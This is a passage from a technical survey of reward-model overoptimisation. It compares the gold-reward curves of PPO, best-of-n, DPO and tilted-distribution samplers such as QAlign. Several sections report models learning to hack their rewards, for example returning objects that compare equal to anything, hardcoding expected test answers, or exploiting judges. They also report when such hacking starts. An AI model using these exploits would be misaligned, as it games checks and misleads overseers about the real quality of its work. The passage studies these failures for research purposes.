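where a and b are positive constants, fitted separately for each method. Larger proxies had a smaller b, while a hardly changed in the reinforcement-learning fits. The researchers chose the best-of-n form from data up to n = 1,000 and then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000. The prediction held up well, which is better evidence for the form than a good fit to existing data.

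Setting the derivative of each curve to zero gives its peak.

| | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at d = | exp(a/b − 1) | a/(2b) |
| Gold gain at the peak | b exp(a/b − 1) | a²/(4b) |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 7.4 times the KL at the peak | 4 times the KL at the peak |

The exponential makes the location of the reinforcement-learning peak very sensitive to b. With illustrative values of a = 0.9 and b = 0.4, the gold reward peaks at 12 nats. Lowering b to 0.3 moves the peak to 55 nats.

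### A slope that no policy can have

For small λ, the tilted distribution raises the mean gold reward by about λ Cov(g, r), and its KL divergence is about λ² Var(r)/2. Eliminating λ gives

gold gain ≈ √2 ρ SD(g) d

where ρ is the correlation between proxy and gold under the reference policy. The equilibrium curve therefore starts as a straight line in d. If ρ is 0.5 and the gold reward has a standard deviation of 1, the slope is 0.71.

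The reinforcement-learning form has an infinite slope at d = 0, because −log d grows without limit as d approaches 0. If the gold reward is sub-Gaussian, no policy, tilted or not, can achieve this, because the divergence bound limits the gold gain to σ√2 d. With σ = 1 and the illustrative constants a = 0.9 and b = 0.4, the formula exceeds this limit when the KL is below 0.08 nats. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the form probably fails near the origin. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the slope finite, but the modified form extrapolated much worse to large divergences.

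The flaw matters more when the formula describes many short runs. Gao and colleagues used it to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model between rounds, assuming that k rounds each cover a distance of d/k and that a and b stay the same. The total gain is then

d(a − b log d + b log k)

which grows without limit as k increases, even though d is fixed. With the same illustrative constants, 13 rounds would be enough to beat the divergence bound at the distance where a single round peaks. The researchers say themselves that the estimate can hold only up to some number of rounds.

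The best-of-n form is easier to reconcile with equilibrium. Suppose that proxy scores are normal under the reference policy, with mean 0 and variance 1, and that outputs with proxy score r have an average gold reward of ρr − cr². Tilting moves the normal distribution up by λ without changing its width, so the gold gain is ρλ − cλ². Since λ = √2 d here, this equals

d(√2 ρ − 2c d)

which is exactly the best-of-n form. The gold reward peaks when the mean proxy score reaches the value at which average quality is highest. This doesn't prove that the rewards in the experiment had these properties, but a curve of this shape can come from equilibrium alone.

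### Best-of-n and PPO at the same divergence

As KL increased, PPO both raised and later lowered the gold reward more slowly than best-of-n. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also describes PPO as using far more KL than best-of-n. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, although PPO started with a larger gap between the two rewards and reached a higher gold peak.

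Best-of-n is close to equilibrium in a precise sense. If no two outputs tie, the probability that it returns y is proportional to

π_ref(y) F(y)^(n−1)

where F(y) is the fraction of the reference policy's outputs that score below y. This is a tilted distribution with log F as the reward and λ = n − 1. It isn't quite the tilted distribution for the proxy itself, but the difference can be small. For a normal proxy, best-of-1,000 raises the mean score by 3.24 standard deviations, 94% of the most that any policy could achieve with the same KL. Khalaf and colleagues get closer still by making the number of draws random. For a proxy expressed as a percentile, their method uses at most 0.007 nats more than the tilted distribution with the same mean reward.

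The comparison with best-of-n therefore gives a way to measure how far PPO was from equilibrium. If a policy q and a tilted distribution π_λ have the same mean proxy reward, then

KL(q ‖ π_ref) = KL(π_λ ‖ π_ref) + KL(q ‖ π_λ)

The extra divergence that q uses equals its KL divergence from the tilted distribution. For example, if PPO reached a given proxy reward at 20 nats and best-of-n reached it at 5, PPO's policy would be at least 15 nats from equilibrium. Using the best-of-n formula doesn't overstate this gap, because the formula gives an upper bound on the KL, as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes. The true value is lower if outputs tie.

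So these PPO runs did not follow the tilted family. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy increase its KL without affecting either reward. Random drift would make the KL grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps, but in the runs without a KL penalty it grew roughly with the square of that number. This suggests that the policy moved steadily, and some of that movement may have been unrelated to the reward.

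In the three-output model, best-of-n falls between the tilted distribution and the plain gradient at the same divergence of 2.3 nats.

| Policy | Mean proxy | Mean gold |
|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution | 1.12 | 0.36 |
| Best of 50 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Plain gradient at t = 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the outputs, so the margin by which an exploit outscores a good answer doesn't affect which one is selected. Even if a policy is close to some equilibrium, its KL alone doesn't determine its gold reward.

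*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared PPO with a reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns the value of each possible next token, varying the KL penalty to get a range of divergences. The two algorithms produced nearly the same curve of reward-model score against KL on summarisation and dialogue datasets. This could mean that both were near the tilted distribution. It could equally mean that both exceeded the minimum KL needed for their scores in similar ways, since both train a network on its own samples.

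### Does a penalty do the same as stopping?

Gao and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty is interchangeable with early stopping, using a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a proxy reward model of the same size. The KL kept rising throughout training without a penalty and levelled off with a large one, but gold reward plotted against KL followed the same curve at every penalty coefficient β. The penalty therefore affected gold reward only by stopping the policy earlier on that curve, as interchangeability predicts.

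At the same KL, however, runs with a penalty had higher proxy rewards than runs without one. Two tilted distributions with the same reference policy, proxy and KL are the same distribution, so they must agree on both scores. At least the unpenalised policies were therefore not at equilibrium, and the penalised ones were closer to it. If the tilted distribution at that KL has λ = 5, a policy whose proxy reward is 0.2 higher is one nat closer to it.

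The experiment thus supports the prediction about gold reward but contradicts the reason for it. In the equilibrium argument, the gold rewards agree because the policies are identical, but in the experiment different policies had the same gold reward. The additional proxy reward was entirely error, and Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other runs because it widened the gap between proxy and gold reward.

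The penalty may raise the proxy reward at a given KL by removing drift that earns no reward. If the proxy and gold rewards kept the same relationship, the penalised runs would then have a higher gold reward before the peak and a lower one after it, but neither happened. PPO also limits how far the policy moves from one round to the next, and Gao and colleagues say they don't know why this seems to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty. They warn that the whole result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings.

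Later sources disagree about whether a penalty only stops training sooner. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL, although training may need more steps to reach that KL. In summarisation experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, KL alone also did not determine the gold reward, since reference resets gave a higher gold reward at a given KL than any fixed β they tried.

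Ackermann and colleagues also trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with either an exact check of the answer or a language model as judge. The judge was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table shows test accuracy after training.

| Model and reward | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, exact check | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, exact check | 72.9% | 72.4% |
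| Qwen2.5 0.5B, judge | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, judge | 1.9% | 55.5% |

The penalty prevented a collapse when the larger model could exploit the judge, but it limited the smaller model's improvement when the reward was accurate. Any other limit on optimisation might do the same. An experiment would have to compare the penalty with early stopping at equal KL to show that the penalty is better.

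### Curves without a separate reward model

Direct alignment algorithms skip both the reward model and the sampling of new outputs. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), rearranges the formula for the tilted distribution so that β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] serves as the reward, then adjusts π until these values predict people's choices. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related algorithms, IPO and SLiC, for overoptimisation. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with reference summaries.

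Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. With a weak constraint, most runs of the 6.9-billion-parameter model did best within the first quarter of an epoch and then got worse. The decline must come from errors in the policy's implicit reward, which the comparisons leave poorly determined for many outputs. Failure to reach equilibrium can't explain it, because a policy is always the tilted distribution for its own implicit reward.

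These data don't show which curve is right. The reinforcement-learning form had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but about the same error as a quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n form with a constant added. Overoptimisation also depended on model size. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest one showed little or no decline under IPO. Gao and colleagues, however, had found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL. The difference may arise because a direct alignment algorithm uses one network as both policy and reward model, so a larger policy is also a better proxy.

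### How much gold reward can preference data buy?

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how a and b depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one for the gold reward itself. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain grows roughly as

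√min{log M, K}

They derive it from a model in which every response has its own independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses suits any given prompt. The gain then cannot exceed

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit in K is the divergence bound applied to the gold reward. The limit in M exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. In the theory, the comparisons give no information about any other response, and the best of 2pM normal draws lies at most about σ√(2 log 2pM) above the mean. Real reward models generalise to responses outside their training data, so the theory is only a rough guide to them.

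To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples per prompt. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, too small a difference to choose between them. √log M fit significantly better than log M for the larger proxies with noise-free labels. The fits were similar when they replaced best-of-n with exponential reweighting of the same samples, which approximates the tilted distribution.

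The upper limit still applies to PPO within the model, because the proof covers any policy that learns about rewards only through the comparisons. The experiments measure only how close selection from a fixed set of samples comes to that limit, and Aouad and colleagues leave policy training to future work. They recommend a KL budget proportional to log M, which is 12.6 nats for 300,000 comparisons if the constant is 1. PPO needed much more KL than best-of-n in the 2022 experiments, so a budget calibrated on best-of-n could stop a PPO run well before its peak.

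We can also learn little from the new law about overoptimisation beyond that peak. The formula is flat once K exceeds log M, and the fits use only the best gold reward for each M, so neither describes the decline. Reweighting 8,192 reference samples would usually miss an exploit that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model, even though a trained policy could produce it often.

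### When does the gold reward start to fall?

In theory, the gold reward can decline gradually, as along the tilted family, or suddenly after a long delay, as under the plain gradient. In training runs that recorded both proxy and gold reward, exploitation of the proxy took over slowly in some, quickly in others, and not at all in still others.

In *(N, K)-Puzzle* (2024), Zhang, Chen and colleagues used PPO without a KL penalty to train a 124-million-parameter model to reach a target number by combining three or four others. With a learned reward, accuracy improved for 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level. With the true reward it kept improving, so the decline came from the reward model and not from PPO becoming unstable. The decline was hard to predict from a best-of-5 test before training, in which choosing answers by the learned reward gave 60% accuracy and choosing by the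 true one gave 61.9%. The reward model ranked the initial policy's answers well, but PPO moved the policy to kinds of answers that were absent from the reward model's training data.

Ackermann and colleagues also recorded the gradient norm. When they trained the 0.5-billion-parameter model against the judge without a penalty, its true accuracy peaked early, then collapsed as the model learned to add extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The gradient norm rose during the collapse. The three-output model behaves similarly under the plain gradient. Its gradient norm starts at 0.13, falls below 0.001 while nearly every output is the good answer, and reaches 0.35 when the exploit is equally common. But a rising norm alone doesn't show that training has left equilibrium, because the variance of the reward also rises along the tilted family as the exploit's share approaches that of the good answer.

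Gold reward can fall before outright exploits become common. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on an incomplete set of tests that it could also exploit, for example by returning an object that compares equal to anything. The average score on the incomplete tests climbed to 0.86, while the score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. Outright exploits became common only over the last sixty steps, eventually making up about 65% of outputs. Before that, the model increasingly wrote programs that passed the incomplete tests without exploiting them but passed only some of the complete tests. The decline therefore had an intermediate stage, unlike the jump from one answer to another in the three-output model.

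Whether a model learns to hack also depends on its initial training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that models given supervised fine-tuning first started with almost no hacking but learned to exploit the proxy within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Two of them reached hacking rates above 96% in the final evaluation. Without that fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to hack. The paper also reports that some models began using the exploit after their true reward stopped improving, while others abandoned correct solutions for it.

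*What Broke & Why* (2026), a training log, also reports late onset. At step 1,000, the model's training reward was about 0.50, while its exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. *What Broke & Why* calls this hacking but elsewhere dates the split between the two scores to step 1,302, so the time of onset is only approximate. Doubling the maximum output length did not prevent another collapse.

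### What decides the timing?

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known error to the reward so that they could observe when the policy began to exploit it. One judge scored the quality of each answer, and a second added 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model once for each combination of four such features and two datasets. Hacking began in six of the eight runs, between steps 68 and 478. In five of these, use of the shortcut increased by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. In the sixth, the shortcut required a strict output format, which the model could produce only 66% of the time when told to.

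The researchers suspect that the two runs without hacking stayed that way because the rewarded behaviour was too rare for the model to discover in the time available. That explanation fits the slow growth of rare outputs under the plain gradient, but the runs don't show what would have happened with longer training.

Features that appeared more often in successful answers early in training also tended to be exploited sooner. The covariance formula accounts for this. If B is 1 when an answer has the feature and 0 otherwise, and s is its quality score, then along the tilted family

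dE[B]/dλ = Cov(B, s) + 0.5 Var(B)

Both terms increase a feature that accompanies good answers, while a feature that accompanies bad answers increases only once the other term outweighs its negative covariance. The pattern comes from only six runs, and we would expect it under other update rules too, so it is more useful for explaining the order of onset than for identifying the path.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, have far more data, from 325 runs on programming problems using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled outputs are hacks. Onset varied with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of outputs sampled per problem. A model that hacked more often before training could take longer to reach onset. Onset also differed between runs with identical settings. When Deng and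 colleagues used five such runs to predict the median onset of five others, the average error was 23.5%.

This variation means that we can't predict the gold reward at a given step from β, the reference policy and the proxy alone. It doesn't refute the prediction that equilibrium is independent of history, because that prediction concerns where training ends, not when hacking begins.

Sampling more outputs per problem could make overoptimisation start earlier, partly because a larger group is more likely to contain a rare hack. This would not happen if each update used exact averages. GRPO's rescaling adds to the effect. If one output in a group of G earns a reward and the others earn nothing, its advantage is √(G − 1). For a hack with a small probability p, the average push towards it per output is therefore about p√(G − 1), which roughly doubles when G rises from 16 to 64.

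The order of the problems also had a large effect. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to a few real runs and used it to choose four problem orders that should delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average under these orders than under four ordinary ones. Putting easy problems first tended to make hacking start earlier, possibly because correct solutions were then too rare to compete with hacks when training reached the hard problems.

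These environments can also be used to test whether training preserves the initial ratio between equally rewarded outputs, because a successful hack and a correct solution earn the same reward. If the initial model solved a problem nine times as often as it hacked it, hacks could make up at most 10% of its outputs on that problem at equilibrium. Hacks could still become the majority overall if many problems had almost no correct solutions at the start. Shared parameters could also make hacks the majority, because a trick that fools the tests on one problem often works on the next, whereas a correct algorithm usually doesn't.

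In one environment, the model could pass by satisfying only the example tests shown in the prompt. At first, most of the outputs that passed this way were honest but incorrect programs, and few hardcoded the expected answers. Yet hardcoding came to dominate during training. This contradicts the prediction that equally rewarded outputs keep their relative proportions, unless hardcoding was concentrated on problems where nothing else earned the reward. The plain gradient with separate logits doesn't explain the result either, because it would have favoured the more common behaviour. Shared parameters could explain the reversal, because hardcoding the visible answers works on every problem.

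## Does a sampler that converges to the tilted distribution overoptimise less?

Most of the trained policies in these experiments stopped away from the tilted distribution, so we can learn little from their overoptimisation about how the tilted distribution would behave. One way to find out is to sample from that distribution without training anything, as Faria and Smith (2025) do in *Sample, Don't Search* with a method called QAlign. QAlign is about as close as text generation gets to a molecular simulation, because it produces a Markov chain (a sequence of answers in which each depends only on the one before) whose long-run distribution is the tilted one.

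### How the chain moves

The chain starts with an answer from the reference policy. Each step then changes the current answer y as follows:

1. Pick a position in y uniformly at random.
2. Keep the text before that position and let the reference policy write the rest, which gives a candidate y′.
3. Score y′ with the reward model and accept it with probability min{1, exp([r(y′) − r(y)]/β) × |y|/|y′|}, where |y| is the length of y in tokens. If the candidate fails, keep y for another step.

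At β = 0.5, a candidate of the same length that scores 0.5 lower has a 37% chance of acceptance, and one that scores 2 lower has a 2% chance.

The acceptance rule comes from the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which enforces detailed balance. The general rule accepts a candidate with probability min{1, R}, where

R = [π_λ(y′) q(y | y′)] / [π_λ(y) q(y′ | y)]

and q(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing y′ from y. The partition function Z appears in both π_λ(y′) and π_λ(y), so it cancels. This leaves exp([r(y′) − r(y)]/β) times π_ref(y′)/π_ref(y). The two answers share an opening, so the second ratio reduces to the probabilities of their endings. The reference policy also wrote those endings, so the same probabilities appear the other way up in the ratio of proposals and cancel too. Only the lengths remain, because the chance of picking a given position is 1/|y| on the way out and 1/|y′| on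 the way back. QAlign therefore needs only samples and scores, and it can run on a closed model that offers neither its weights nor its token probabilities.

A step of Langevin dynamics moves every atom slightly, guided by a force. Text has no comparable force, so the reference policy proposes changes without using the reward, which only affects whether they are accepted. A single step can replace almost the whole answer, much as polymer physicists cut a chain molecule at a random point and regrow the rest. Because a step can rewrite an answer from its first token, the sampler can get from any answer to any other, and its averages eventually match those of the tilted distribution wherever it starts.

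QAlign also starts a new chain for every prompt and changes no parameters. An exploit found on one programming problem therefore can't become more likely on the next, as it can when fine-tuning updates parameters shared across problems.

### More compute or more pressure on the proxy

Running the chain for more steps brings it closer to a target fixed by β, whereas increasing n in best-of-n changes the target. Faria and Smith show that if proxy scores are normal under the reference policy with standard deviation σ, best-of-n roughly resembles a tilted distribution whose β falls as n grows. Their formula gives a β of 0.42σ at n = 100 and 0.27σ at n = 10,000. The typical scores match well, but the spread narrows only under best-of-n. Training without a penalty also keeps increasing the optimisation pressure. Under the natural gradient, λ equals the training time.

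The three-output model shows how this affects the gold reward. Suppose every step of the chain proposes a complete new output. The table gives the mean gold reward of the output that best-of-n selects and of the chain's current output.

| Draws or steps | Best-of-n | Chain, β = 0.5 | Chain, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | −0.26 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
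| 10,000 | −1.00 | 0.40 | −0.19 |

At β = 0.5 the chain's gold reward soon settles at 0.40. At β = 0.2 it peaks at 0.86 after about 35 steps, then falls as the chain reaches the exploit, which takes about 1,000 proposals on average. A chain converging to a bad equilibrium can therefore show the same rise and fall as ordinary overoptimisation, but its decline stops at −0.19, while best-of-n continues down to −1. Convergence is not always an advantage, since best-of-100 gets twice the gold reward of the settled chain at β = 0.5.

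Real reward models can cause equally steep declines under best-of-n. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) generated answers with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and selected them with an open reward model. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% by n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

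Their remedy changes the reward. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical GSM8K answers, then subtract its prediction error from each score, which penalises unusual answers. At n = 512 this raised accuracy to 81.1% on GSM8K and 11.0% on BigBench-Hard. Selecting by the penalty alone gave 22.1% on BigBench-Hard, so including the reward model's score lowered accuracy there. Convergence to the tilted distribution wouldn't fix a reward like that, although a high β would limit the harm.

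### What QAlign achieved

Faria and Smith first tested QAlign on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a reward model trained for mathematics. They generated up to 4,096 solutions per problem and used accuracy as the gold reward. On GSM8K, best-of-n initially had a lower error rate than QAlign, but then its error rate started to rise. Majority voting, which returns the most common final answer among independent samples, soon stopped improving. Weighted majority voting, which gives each sample a weight of exp(r/β), did well at first but later fell behind. QAlign's error rate kept falling. On GSM-Symbolic, which varies the wording and numbers of GSM8K problems, all the methods did worse and QAlign only matched plain majority voting.

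A second experiment used a general reward model and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model before preference training. The comparison included the developers' DPO-trained version of Tülu 3, also with voting over its samples. The table gives accuracy in percent with 1,024 samples per prompt.

| Benchmark | Best-of-n | Majority voting | Weighted majority voting | QAlign | DPO, majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
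| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

QAlign had the best average, but it beat DPO only on MATH500 and TruthfulQA. The DPO model was slightly ahead on the other three benchmarks.

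### Voting, β and slow mixing

QAlign votes over the answers in its chain, so its result isn't the average quality of a sample from the tilted distribution. On IFEval, which tests instruction following and has no short final answers to count, it picks the response that overlaps most with the others. Plain voting, without a reward model, accounts for about two thirds of QAlign's average lead over best-of-n.

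In the three-output model, a vote over many samples returns the most common output, which is the good answer when λ is between 2.2 and 4.6 and the exploit when λ is higher. At β = 0.35, voting therefore raises the gold reward from an average of 0.49 for a single sample to 1, and hides the fact that some samples are exploits. At β = 0.2, it lowers the gold reward from an average of −0.19 to −1, because the vote always returns the exploit.

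Weighted majority voting is a better control than best-of-n. It weights samples from the reference policy to estimate the vote under the tilted distribution, so with the same β and unlimited compute it would return the same answers as QAlign. The 5-point gap between them on MATH500 must then come from how well each method approximates that distribution with limited compute. Weighting may work badly when a few high-scoring samples have most of the weight, which could explain why it did so much worse than plain voting on IFEval.

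The choice of β also favours QAlign in the comparison with best-of-n. Faria and Smith chose β so that the chain accepted about half of its candidates on GSM8K training problems. This keeps the chain moving, but it also keeps the target distribution close to the reference policy. If scores were normal and every step rewrote the whole answer, a 50% acceptance rate would imply a β of about 1.05σ and a KL divergence of 0.45 nats from the reference policy. Real steps keep part of the answer, so the candidate's score tends to be closer to the current one, and the true divergence is probably higher. But 0.45 nats corresponds to roughly best-of-3, while best-of-1,024 lies up to 5.9 nats away, so the experiment probably compared a lightly optimised distribution with a heavily optimised one.

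A chain may also be far from its target when it stops. If each step picks a position uniformly in a 300-token answer, only one step in 30 picks one of the first ten tokens, so the chain can spend a long time rewriting the end of a solution that went wrong at the start. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) attributes slow mixing in a similar chain to this uniform choice, because the choices that matter are few and clustered where the model is most uncertain. Concentrating the moves there made the paper's sampler up to 12.6 times faster, with the best or joint-best accuracy in five of nine settings.

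Slow mixing can keep a sampler from finding exploits, much as an energy barrier keeps a short simulation away from a hole in a learned potential. If the reference policy writes an exploit once in a million answers, 1,024 complete rewrites have only a 0.1% chance of proposing it. A better sampler can find exploits faster, for example by rewriting only the endings of answers. Suppose the exploit consists of three unusual phrases, one in each third of the answer, and each has a 1% chance of appearing. If every phrase raises the reward enough for the chain to keep it, the chain can collect them from left to right in about 900 steps, while best-of-n would need about a million draws.

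*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) suggests partially checking convergence by comparing the distribution of rewards in the sampler's output with the one the target would produce. A mismatch proves that the sampler hasn't converged, but a match is weaker evidence that it has, because very different sets of answers can have the same rewards.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n, the method for which Khalaf and colleagues derived the turning-point condition, is a simpler sampler with a fixed target. It draws n outputs from the reference policy and returns one with probability proportional to exp(r/β). The sample count n controls how closely it approximates the target and β controls how strongly it optimises the proxy, while ordinary best-of-n uses n for both.

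*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves how fast the method converges. If π_n is the distribution of the returned output,

KL(π_λ ‖ π_n) ≤ log(1 + C²/n)

where C is the standard deviation of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, divided by its mean. For large n the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the paper shows that no faster rate is possible in general. The divergence runs from the target to the sampler, so a small value means that the sampler isn't missing much of the target.

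In the three-output model, C² is 2.3 at β = 0.5, so 100 draws bring the sampler within about 0.02 nats of the target. At β = 0.2, C² is 343, and guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 nats takes about 3,300 draws. At β = 0.04, the same guarantee takes about 180 billion draws if it must hold for any rewards between 0 and 1 and any reference policy. With a right-or-wrong checker and a reference policy that is right 10% of the time, C² is never more than 9, and 100 draws are enough for that guarantee.

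*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* reports that soft best-of-n reduces overoptimisation compared with ordinary best-of-n, especially when the reward model is poor. We would expect this because soft best-of-n's pressure on the proxy stays bounded as n grows. This reduction doesn't mean that the limiting distribution has a high gold reward.

### Samplers against policy-gradient training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, compared a Markov chain with GRPO, without using a reward model for the chain. Their target is the power distribution, proportional to π_ref(y)^α with α = 4. Since

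π_ref(y)^α = π_ref(y) exp((α − 1) log π_ref(y))

it is a tilted distribution with λ = 3 and the model's own log-probability as the proxy reward. Correctness is then the gold reward. The chain uses the same kind of move as QAlign, but it builds the answer in blocks of 192 tokens and takes ten steps after adding each block. The table gives the accuracy of single answers, in percent. GRPO trained on competition mathematics problems, so the programming benchmark HumanEval was outside its training domain.

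| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 |
| | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 |
| | GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Base model | 40.0 | 21.3 |
| | Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 |
| | GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 |

An α of 4 gave the highest accuracy, but accuracy changed little for values above 2. Accuracy had stopped rising by 10 steps per block. The chain also solved more problems than GRPO when allowed several attempts, so it kept more of the base model's variety.

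These results strongly support sampling, but they don't test whether a policy gradient exploits a proxy more than a sampler does, because the two methods had different targets. GRPO optimised a reward for correct answers, while the chain used likelihood.

Other work supports the general finding. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reproduced it. The Markov chain took 4.1 minutes per prompt, while the paper's own approximation took 0.36 minutes. *Power-SMC* (2026) targeted the same distribution using sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many partial answers in parallel and periodically copies those with high weights. It matched or beat the chain in 13 of 16 model-benchmark combinations and ran 7 to 40 times faster.

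Harder problems gave a less favourable result. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied Karan and Du's method to Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. On the 90 older problems, the chain got 10.0% right, the same as ordinary sampling and less than the 11.1% from always choosing the most likely next token. On the 30 problems from 2025, it got 13.75% right, compared with 9.6% for ordinary sampling and 13.3% for choosing the most likely token. Across all 120 problems, the share of answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Language models often assign high likelihood to repetitive text, so this looks like the sampler overoptimising likelihood without a trained policy.

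Another option is to train a model on a sampler's output. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) does this for diffusion models and attributes overoptimisation in reinforcement learning partly to mode-seeking. Such training could help a model match its target, but the model would also reproduce any exploits the target contains.

### A test at equal KL

A fair test would give PPO and the sampler the same reference policy and proxy, then compare the gold reward of single samples at the same KL divergence. If one method's answers are chosen by voting, the other's should be too. Varying β would trace a curve for each method, as *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* did for two training algorithms. At a β as mild as QAlign's appears to be, rejection sampling might replace the Markov chain. It gives exact samples, and *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) notes that the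 number of draws it needs depends on the largest ratio of target to reference probability. If scores were normally distributed up to a maximum of four standard deviations (4σ) above the mean, a β of 1.05σ would require about 30 draws per exact sample.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) comes close to such a test. It estimates the tilted distribution's reward and KL divergence from reference samples alone, then plots PPO and GRPO checkpoints against the resulting curve on a safety dataset and a summarisation dataset. Best-of-n stayed close to the curve, while PPO and GRPO earned substantially less reward at the same KL. This confirms on newer data that policy-gradient training can end far from the tilted distribution. But the curve describes the reward being optimised, so the comparison doesn't show which method has the higher gold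 reward. Faria and Smith's experiments measure a form of gold reward, but they report no KL divergences and include no PPO baseline.

The sampler wouldn't necessarily overoptimise less. In the three-output model, the plain gradient achieved a higher gold reward than the tilted distribution at the same KL because it barely changed the probability of the rare exploit. The order reverses if we swap the gold rewards of the two high-scoring outputs, so that the exploit is the more common one. A test with a single reward model could therefore favour either method, depending on whether that model's worst errors are rare or common under the reference policy.
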